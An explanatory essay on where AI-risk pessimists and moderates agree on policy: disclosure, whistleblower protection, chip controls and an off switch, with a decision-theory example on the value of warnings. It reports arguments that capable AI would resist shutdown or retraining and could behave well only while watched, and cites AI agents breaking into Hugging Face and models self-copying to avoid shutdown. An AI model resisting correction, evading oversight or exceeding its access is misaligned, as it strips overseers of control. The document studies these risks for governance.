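# Policy measures supported by both alignment pessimists and moderates

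## Who the pessimists and moderates are, and what each wants

Alignment pessimists and moderates are two loosely defined groups who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, but disagree about how hard the danger is to avoid. Pessimists think building superintelligence with present methods would probably end in disaster, and they want governments to halt development. Moderates think developers and governments can manage the danger, and they want development to continue under conditions. People in both groups still ask governments for many of the same laws and preparations.

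The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the handful of companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers create such a model by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than by writing it line by line. Training takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Because this hardware is physical, a government that wants to limit AI can monitor it.

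Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable model can still be misaligned, because it can process an instruction correctly and then do something else. Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies might build it sooner through automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Each generation would then help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people would have less time between generations to find and fix alignment problems.

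Pessimists and moderates share much of their history. As Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known pessimist, wrote around 1998 that humanity should reach the technological singularity as fast as possible. In 2010 he introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment. By then he had spent years looking for a way to design a benevolent AI and had found none that seemed good enough. The two groups now disagree most openly about Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, largely because of safety concerns. Many people close to Yudkowsky think it is hypocritical for a company to warn of catastrophe while building the technology. Anthropic's defenders answer that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research on the most advanced models, set standards that rivals feel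 pressure to match, and warn governments with authority.

### The case for stopping

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the pessimist argument at length. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and whose president is Nate Soares. *The Problem* argues that a system able to carry out long projects in a world full of surprises has to keep steering toward a target when obstacles turn up, which is all MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has no desires, yet it plays to win whatever its opponent does. By the same argument, a much more capable system aimed at some outcome in the outside world would treat attempts to switch it off or retrain it like any other obstacle, because it could not achieve anything while switched off.

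The outcome then depends heavily on which goal the system has, and MIRI thinks developers cannot choose it. Training rewards behaviour but gives engineers no way to put a particular goal inside a model or check that it is there. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them cravings for sugar and fat. Those cravings led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Following work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, MIRI separates outer alignment, picking a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, from inner alignment, getting any particular goal into the system. MIRI considers both problems unsolved and inner alignment more fundamental.

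MIRI sees all this as a reason to stop because developers can't count on learning from their mistakes, as engineers usually do. It argues that many of the failures that matter will not appear in weaker, safer systems, so developers would have to solve those problems on the first critical try, and some mistakes would kill everyone. MIRI compares this to watching a person handle power in a board game. An observer learns nothing about whether that person would abuse real power, at least if the player knows that someone is watching. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

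Other pessimists give similar figures. Soares said on a podcast in October 2026 that it looked more than 50% likely that "we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has gone as high as 99.99% (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Pessimists want governments to agree on an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2025 paper by its governance team compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The team accepts only the one in which countries build an "off switch", meaning the means to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it to stop frontier work for a long time. The halt would have to be global and enforceable, and it would last until scientists knew how to build powerful systems safely. Many uses of AI could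 continue, including narrow systems for biology and medicine. The halt would require a great deal of enforcement, and by Gioino's account, Soares could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if the people running them had a real chance of producing superintelligence.

### The case for going on under conditions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent moderate. Scribner records his estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome as 10% to 25%. Amodei objects to treating such a figure as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Safeguards and tests determine whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside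 it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose large benefits, especially in medicine, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a question of fact, whether safe development is possible. A moderate who came to accept MIRI's claim about the first critical try would have a strong reason to change sides.

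The two sides disagree about how much today's models can teach us about aligning far stronger ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time for alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls present models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of studying them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI doubts that lessons from weaker systems carry over to far stronger ones. Experiments on today's models can shift opinion about this but can hardly settle it, because the dispute is about how far their results apply. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that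 Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That criticism seems fair for the passages about the basic choice to build AI.

Amodei also distances himself from the pessimists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The charge of fatalism does not fit Soares, who said on the same podcast that he does not think doom is inevitable and is working to prevent it.

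Other moderates sound much less confident than Amodei. Evan Hubinger, whose work MIRI draws on, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, while still working at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc sees a trap in which people at the companies believe the risk is real but also believe that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least.

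Moderates ultimately want development to continue while developers meet conditions. Amodei calls his version pacing. In his September essay he asked for outside evaluators with employee-level access inside each frontier company, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. By November he was outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Training would continue throughout, but companies would spend longer aligning and safeguarding their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

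### People in between, and people who doubt the danger

Many people hold views between these positions. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, far above Amodei's figure and far below MIRI's.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "p(doom)", the chance of an AI catastrophe | Scribner |
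| MIRI's research leadership | above 90% | extinction, without an aggressive policy response | MIRI |
| Nate Soares | above 50% | humanity has less than a decade left | Gioino |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "p(doom)" | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "p(doom)" | Scribner |
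| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Stanciuc |

The figures measure different things. Some are about extinction and others about any catastrophe, which for some people includes the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Only some have a deadline, and MIRI's depends on what governments do. The figures are also unstable. MIRI quotes Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%, but Hinton also says that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

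A probability estimate does not determine which policy someone supports, either. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay by a self-described alignment pessimist, responds to the physicist Max Tegmark's division of the AI safety community into two camps. The essay instead describes two plans, one to stop the race to superintelligence through international agreement and the other to try to make the transition go well even if the race continues. Someone who expects the race to continue may work on making it safer and still think a stop would be better. The author says the plans are not opposed and that many people who work on safety within the race could also support a stop. One commenter objected that the plans trade off directly, because people who are not trying to stop the race have a reason to want the most safety-minded company to win it.

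Both groups differ from people who doubt the catastrophic scenarios altogether. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world much as electricity or the internet did, with slow adoption holding back its effects. Accelerationists want faster development. They fear that established companies will use safety rules to shut out smaller ones, and that people might die because of a delay. Researchers on bias and fairness, such as Timnit Gebru, object that speculative disasters draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

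Some of these people still support rules that pessimists and moderates want. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Politicians have joined them for their own reasons. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI, and Justen notes that Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were on the same side as Josh Hawley and Rand Paul.

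### The position in late 2026

Both groups are arguing about systems that already do much of the work of building AI. In 2025 AI agents became able to automate software tasks that take hours, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In July about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei gave the break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for slowing down. He also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Soares told his interviewer that the break-in gave him hope because it publicly demonstrated part of his argument without, as far as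 anyone knows, causing lasting harm. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Six measures short of a halt have supporters in both groups:

- Disclosure: developers publish what their most capable models can do, what risks they have found and how they limit them.
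- Incident reporting: developers tell the authorities when a model causes or threatens serious harm.
- Whistleblower protection: the law shields employees who report dangers from retaliation.
- Chip export controls: governments restrict sales of advanced AI chips to rival countries, above all China.
- Chip tracking and use checks: governments find out roughly where AI chips are and what their owners use them for.
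- An off switch: governments prepare the means to restrict or halt dangerous AI before they decide whether to use them.

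## Documents in which opposing sides endorsed the same measures

Since 2024, several people who publicly disagree about AI risk have written down what they agree on. Two of the best-known documents are joint statements by opponents. Two others come from single institutions, where researchers looked for measures or goals that people with very different expectations could accept.

### Ball and Kokotajlo on transparency

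In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Two people who had disagreed about the bill, and still did, published a joint proposal the following month, TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and now ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dean Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

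- Capabilities: a company tells the public when it first sees a major new capability in a model, even one still in development. It need not explain how it got there, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Intended behaviour: companies publish the documents that set out the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Safety cases: companies publish their reasons for thinking that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least that it won't cause a catastrophe. They may black out sensitive details.
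- Whistleblowers: the law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

They gave three reasons for the second measure. Users could tell whether odd behaviour was intended, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. Outsiders would also spot problems in the documents sooner. They considered the democratic reason most important: people deserve to know what principles companies are training into systems that will spread through the economy and government.

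Ball and Kokotajlo based their case for the whole package on uncertainty. Forecasters expected AI in the next decade to be anything from a tool like the word processor to something like a new and smarter species, and neither author claimed to know which was right. The people best placed to find out worked inside a few companies that had largely stopped publishing their research. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that an uninformed public might pass foolish laws or fail to pass necessary ones. They also thought a company could build a world-changing system more or less in secret, which would give it and perhaps a few officials far too much power. Both people who mainly fear bad regulation and those who mainly fear reckless development can accept this argument.

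Some of the proposal's requirements were modest. Each company's own safety plan would determine what counted as a major capability, so a company with a lax plan would have less to announce. The public and other scientists would read and comment on safety cases, but no regulator would have to approve them. Both authors thought the whistleblower provisions in the final version of SB 1047 were close to ideal and suggested starting from them.

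### The authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

A year later, Kokotajlo found common ground with opponents whose views were further from his own. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In November 2025, he and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote the Common Ground essay for Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor.

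The two sides had very different forecasts for strong AGI, their term for AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The essay grew out of a failed attempt to sharpen the dispute. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise they could not. Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others, and the group rewrote it until everyone thought it represented their views. Its first five points are mostly about how AI would develop. The remaining six are about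 what to do:

- Alignment is unsolved (point 6). People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not rely on alignment as the only defence, or the last one.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making (point 7).
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal safe harbours (point 8).
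- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and to evaluate models themselves (point 9).
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too (point 10).
- A secret intelligence explosion, meaning rapid recursive self-improvement out of public view, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one (point 11).

The two sides still disagree about how well some of these measures will work. Both want safeguards that would work even if a model were misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think such safeguards can do much of the work of managing AI. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects the safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment much more urgent. The team also thinks it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has passed rigorous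 checks.

Point 11 is perhaps the most surprising, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence. They expect a shortage of real-world data and similar obstacles to slow it down. But they accept that they might be wrong, and secrecy would make it harder to notice if they are. Both sides therefore want companies to tell the public quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and alignment methods.

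One of the shared forecasts already looks wrong. The group expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI regularly made impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. The policy points depend less on such forecasts, because the group chose them as sensible steps whichever side turned out to be right about the pace of progress.

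### Measures chosen to be worth taking either way

Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes scientific and technological progress. Their full list appears in a longer paper with colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), which responds to an open letter from AI company employees about pacing. The seven authors did not come from opposing camps, but they were unsure themselves and wrote for readers who disagreed. They thought the evidence showed rapid progress towards automating AI research, but found it much less clear how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. They also doubted whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, and did not ask the government to begin it.

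They looked instead for preparations that few people would regret. A measure had to meet five criteria:

- It targets only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
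- It does not set up a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion makes the list useful to people with different estimates of risk. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, are worth having even if no AI system ever escapes human control. The fourth guards against measures that would let less careful rivals take the lead.

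The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. Under transparency, the authors want Congress to require disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated AI R&D, along with incident reports, whistleblower protection and publication of the documents that describe intended model behaviour. Companies would choose whether to publish more general information about their research, such as how much of it AI now does. On state capacity, the authors want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, to receive at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside frontier companies.

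For risk management, CAISI would write guidelines in advance, including thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a threshold were crossed, the government and companies would consider moving researchers and compute from the riskiest automated research to safety work, defences or ordinary products. A new consortium would coordinate the development of ways to verify how others use their compute. The resilience measures cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the diplomatic measures include talks with China on shared guidelines.

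A pessimist would stop agreeing with the authors when they turn to competition with China. The authors want tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, and they support location verification, which would also help to enforce a halt. But they also want enough electricity and data centres to keep the United States ahead. Someone trying to stop frontier development has little reason to help build more capacity for it, even if a longer American lead would, as the authors argue, give more time to manage the risks.

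*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy research institute RAND, looks for goals that rival camps could share. Yuan (2026), in a summary for Chinese readers with the same title, describes a debate stuck between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. That argument tends to obscure the question of how humanity keeps the ability to direct its own future. The paper gives two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI systems, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build the institutions that make this possible.

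Yuan writes that neither the United States nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course. A pessimist, a moderate and an accelerationist could all accept that statement and still disagree about every bill in Congress, so agreement at this level is worth less than agreement on a specific measure. Predd and colleagues hope to turn the polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

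### What surveys of experts add

Surveys give some idea of how common the views expressed in joint documents are. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues published a survey through GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society what those companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. Because agreement was so high, the results gave little indication of which measures mattered most.

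Risto Uuk and colleagues asked a harder question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They had 76 experts judge whether each of 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks, including weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. The share who thought a measure effective varied with the risk:

| Measure | Experts who judged it effective |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 70–91% |
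| Third-party audits | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

The last row goes further than any of the joint documents. Even for the risk where the fewest experts thought thresholds would work, about half did. These figures don't show levels of political support, because an expert can think a measure effective but oppose making it law.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent survey, which reached people outside the AI safety field. Its respondents, surveyed between April and July 2026, were 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported the work. Asked how well various approaches would reduce catastrophic risk, 74% gave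 model testing one of the top two scores on a five-point scale, and 69% did so for technical safeguards. The summary of results puts both figures about five percentage points higher. International coordination came last, at 44%, with answers spread widely across the scale. This result is awkward for pessimists, whose halt would depend on such coordination, and for moderates who hope to bring authoritarian states into an agreement on pacing.

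The same survey shows that agreement can weaken when people are asked about details. Of the 42 people who answered its cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard. But they split three ways over whether it should be federal, sector-specific or a mixture, and no option got more than 36%.

### How the lists compare

The table covers the three lists of specific measures. A dash means that the measure does not appear.

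| Measure | Ball and Kokotajlo in TIME | Common Ground essay in Asterisk | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of new capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, but voluntary |
| Publication of intended model behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law |
| Disclosure of safety reasoning or risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law |
| Incident reporting | – | Yes | Yes, by law |
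| Outside evaluation of models | – | Yes, by independent auditors | Yes, organised by CAISI |
| More government expertise | – | Yes | Yes |
| No AI control of critical systems | – | Yes | – |
| Chip export controls | – | – | Yes |
| Checks on where chips are and how people use them | – | – | Yes |
| Plans for slowing risky research | – | – | Guidelines only |
| An immediate halt | – | – | – |
| New liability rules for AI developers | – | – | – |
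| Licences for frontier developers | – | – | – |

The measures in the last three rows would constrain companies most. An immediate halt would stop their main work, liability would make them pay for harm their models cause, and licensing would let a government refuse permission to train or release a model. Ball and Kokotajlo came closest to discussing licensing when they ruled out regulatory approval of safety cases. The institute's fifth criterion also weighs against creating a powerful licensing agency. But a joint list leaves out whatever one of its authors won't accept, so the omissions don't show that every author opposes these measures or thinks disclosure is enough.

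Agreement on disclosure and whistleblowers extends well beyond pessimists and moderates, since Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither group. There is less evidence of agreement from the most pessimistic side. Kokotajlo takes the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, but nobody from MIRI helped write any of the four documents. Chip controls and checks on chips appear only in the institute's list. Everyone who wrote that list worked on the same project, so it isn't enough to show that opponents agree about hardware.

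## Why people with different estimates of risk can want the same measure

Opponents can endorse the same list of measures while agreeing on little else, so it matters why each of them wants a given measure. Their agreement will probably survive new evidence if they share a reason, but it may end if their reasons differ and events support one over the other. Sometimes they use the same word for different measures and don't agree on the policy itself.

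### Three kinds of agreement

In the simplest case, people want the same measure for the same reason. For example, Kokotajlo's team and Narayanan and Kapoor both want quick public disclosure. Their reason, as they wrote in Asterisk, is that secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination, which people may need however far the technology goes.

People can also want the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a law protecting endangered species. Some people may support it because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species might one day provide a medicine. Sunstein thinks judges often reach agreement this way. They have to decide many cases quickly alongside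 colleagues with other philosophies, so they agree on the result and a narrow rule that explains it, without settling the deeper principle.

Controls on AI chips appeal to people with different estimates of risk. Fist and colleagues want them so that the United States keeps its lead over China and has more time to manage the risks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how governments could use such controls to impose a long moratorium on dangerous AI. Both sides can support a rule that keeps advanced chips out of China, but a global moratorium would eventually have to restrict American buyers too.

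People can agree on the word "pacing" without agreeing on a policy. Amodei uses it to mean a speed limit on training, while Fist and colleagues use it to mean shifting resources away from the riskiest automated research. They warn that without better ways to verify how others use their chips, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause, which a pessimist would welcome but Amodei would not.

Vague wording can make agreement possible. Sunstein points out that legislators have often been able to create a large regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that means. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to writing constitutions. But if a law required only that an agency pace AI, whoever ran the agency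 would be left to settle the whole dispute.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They wanted people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with people who worry about much more capable future systems. They thought such agreements suit urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute can't be settled soon. As a precedent, they described the experts who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. The experts maintained close agreement on concrete policy goals, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty on such systems.

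Stix and Maas also see drawbacks. The parties haven't examined where they disagree, so they can't tell which future question will break the agreement. Acting early may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about vague wording. A call for "responsible" AI development commits nobody to anything, yet it makes the remaining disagreement harder to discuss. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

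### The value of information and of keeping options open

People who share values but estimate a risk differently can support the same measure for different reasons. Two concepts from decision theory help explain this.

The value of information is the benefit a person can expect from learning something before making a choice. For someone who is neutral about risk, analysts usually measure it as an expected gain in money, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Information that could not change the choice has no value in this sense.

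Option value is the benefit of still being able to choose later. The OECD defines a closely related term, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Their standard case is wild land, where a government that waits can still build later, but a government that builds can't bring the wilderness back. Keeping the option open has this value only because the government may learn something in the meantime. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that when the only choice is whether to develop, quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

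### A worked example

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how this applies to AI. Suppose that AI is dangerous with probability p and otherwise safe. Continuing to develop dangerous AI causes a loss of 100. Halting safe AI causes a loss of 20, because people go without its benefits. Halting dangerous AI or continuing with safe AI causes no loss.

Continuing therefore has an expected loss of 100p, and halting has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), so halting is better when p is above 1/6, or about 17%. A moderate who puts p at 0.1 continues, because his expected loss is 10 if he continues and 18 if he halts. A pessimist who puts p at 0.8 halts, because her expected loss is 4 if she halts and 80 if she continues. They choose opposite policies even though they agree about how bad each outcome would be.

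Now suppose that a warning signal may appear before the decision, such as a test in which a model resists being switched off. It appears in 70% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

| | Chance of danger at the start | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 44% | 4% |
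| Pessimist | 80% | 97% | 57% |

The moderate now halts if he sees a warning and continues if he doesn't. He still loses 100 if AI is dangerous and no warning appears, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3, and 20 if AI is safe but a false warning appears, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1. His expected loss is 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, down from 10, so the signal is worth 5.2 to him.

The signal doesn't help a pessimist who decides alone. Even without a warning, she puts the danger at 57%, far above the 17% threshold for halting, so she halts either way. With the same rate of false alarms, the signal would have to appear in more than 95% of dangerous worlds before its absence could change her decision.

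Her position is different if the moderate decides, because the signal could persuade him to halt. Without it he will continue, and she expects to lose 80. With it, he will halt whenever a warning appears. By her estimate the remaining losses are 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 from missed danger and 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4 from false alarms, or 24.4 in all. The signal is therefore worth 55.6 to her, more than ten times what it is worth to the moderate, who wants it to guide his own decision.

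### Whether evidence persuades

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that when two people start from different estimates, each expects new evidence, on average, to bring the other closer to their own view. The proof assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule, but with only two possible states of the world, as here, it needs no special assumptions about the evidence. In the example, the pessimist expects the test to raise the moderate's estimate from 10% to about 27% on average, while the moderate expects it to lower the pessimist's from 80% to about 63%, so both can support the test.

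Real people expect evidence to change others' minds less than this. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) told participants what another person believed and how accurate that person's next piece of information would be. The questions included ordinary factual ones and politically charged ones. Participants expected the information to move the other person towards the participant's own view, but they expected hardly more movement when the information was better. They also underestimated how much others would respond to evidence. A pessimist who thinks like this will undervalue good tests, because she underestimates how far they could move a moderate.

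The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that would bring opponents together on AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

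The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. That gap was much wider than the one between most moderates and pessimists, so the figure may be too low for the dispute over a halt. A small change of belief can also change the decision of someone who is already close to the threshold.

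The project gives some support to the idea that evidence can persuade people. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. But the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Tests designed by one side could therefore easily miss what would persuade the other.

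### Why disclosure and the ability to halt belong together

The example so far assumes that someone is able to halt. The next table shows each person's expected loss in the cases that arise without that assumption.

| Who can halt | Is there a signal? | Moderate's expected loss | Pessimist's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | 10 | 80 |
| Nobody | Yes | 10 | 80 |
| The moderate | No | 10 | 80 |
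| The moderate | Yes | 4.8 | 24.4 |
| The pessimist | Either way | 18 | 4 |

Information about risk has no value if nobody can halt development in response to it. The ability to halt is also useless if the moderate has no signal, because he will continue as before. Each becomes valuable to both people only when the moderate has the other as well. This is the case for pursuing disclosure laws and an off switch together, even though a bill on one rarely mentions the other.

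Barnett and Scher make a similar case for readiness. They admit that people may not agree on a halt, but say it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. They add that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and other security threats, so people who doubt the alignment problem have reasons to want that ability too. The last row of the table suggests why a moderate might still hesitate. If the pessimist controls the switch, she will use it at once, which the moderate estimates is worse than having no switch. Agreement on building one therefore depends partly on who will control it.

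### Premises that could fail

The most doubtful premise is that warning signs will come in time. Fist and colleagues say that automated R&D could speed up AI progress "with little warning", and both sides in Asterisk expect evaluations to miss some misaligned behaviour. If half of the true warnings arrived too late to act on, the moderate's expected loss would rise from 4.8 to 8.3 and the pessimist's from 24.4 to 52.4. If timely warnings appeared in fewer than 18% of dangerous worlds, the moderate would do best to ignore all warnings, because too many of those he saw would be false.

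The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a warning that came before any catastrophe. It is weak evidence that the next warning will also come before a catastrophe, since MIRI's central claim is that many of the worst failures won't appear in weaker systems at all. A pessimist who accepts that claim would put the 70% much lower. She could still support testing but consider it a poor substitute for an immediate halt. She may also fear false reassurance, because a moderate who sees no warning becomes more confident whether or not AI is safe.

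People can sometimes learn by trying a policy instead of waiting for a signal. Hirsch (2016), in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, models two people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, and shows that trying policies and observing the results can ease the conflict. That works if they survive a bad result, but if the pessimists are right, no one would survive building superintelligence to learn from it.

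The example also assumes that the decider acts on a warning. If the moderate halted after only half the warnings he saw, the pessimist's expected loss would be 52.2, about the same as if half the true warnings came too late. Amodei's call to slow down after the Hugging Face break-in suggests warnings have some effect, though he did not ask for a halt.

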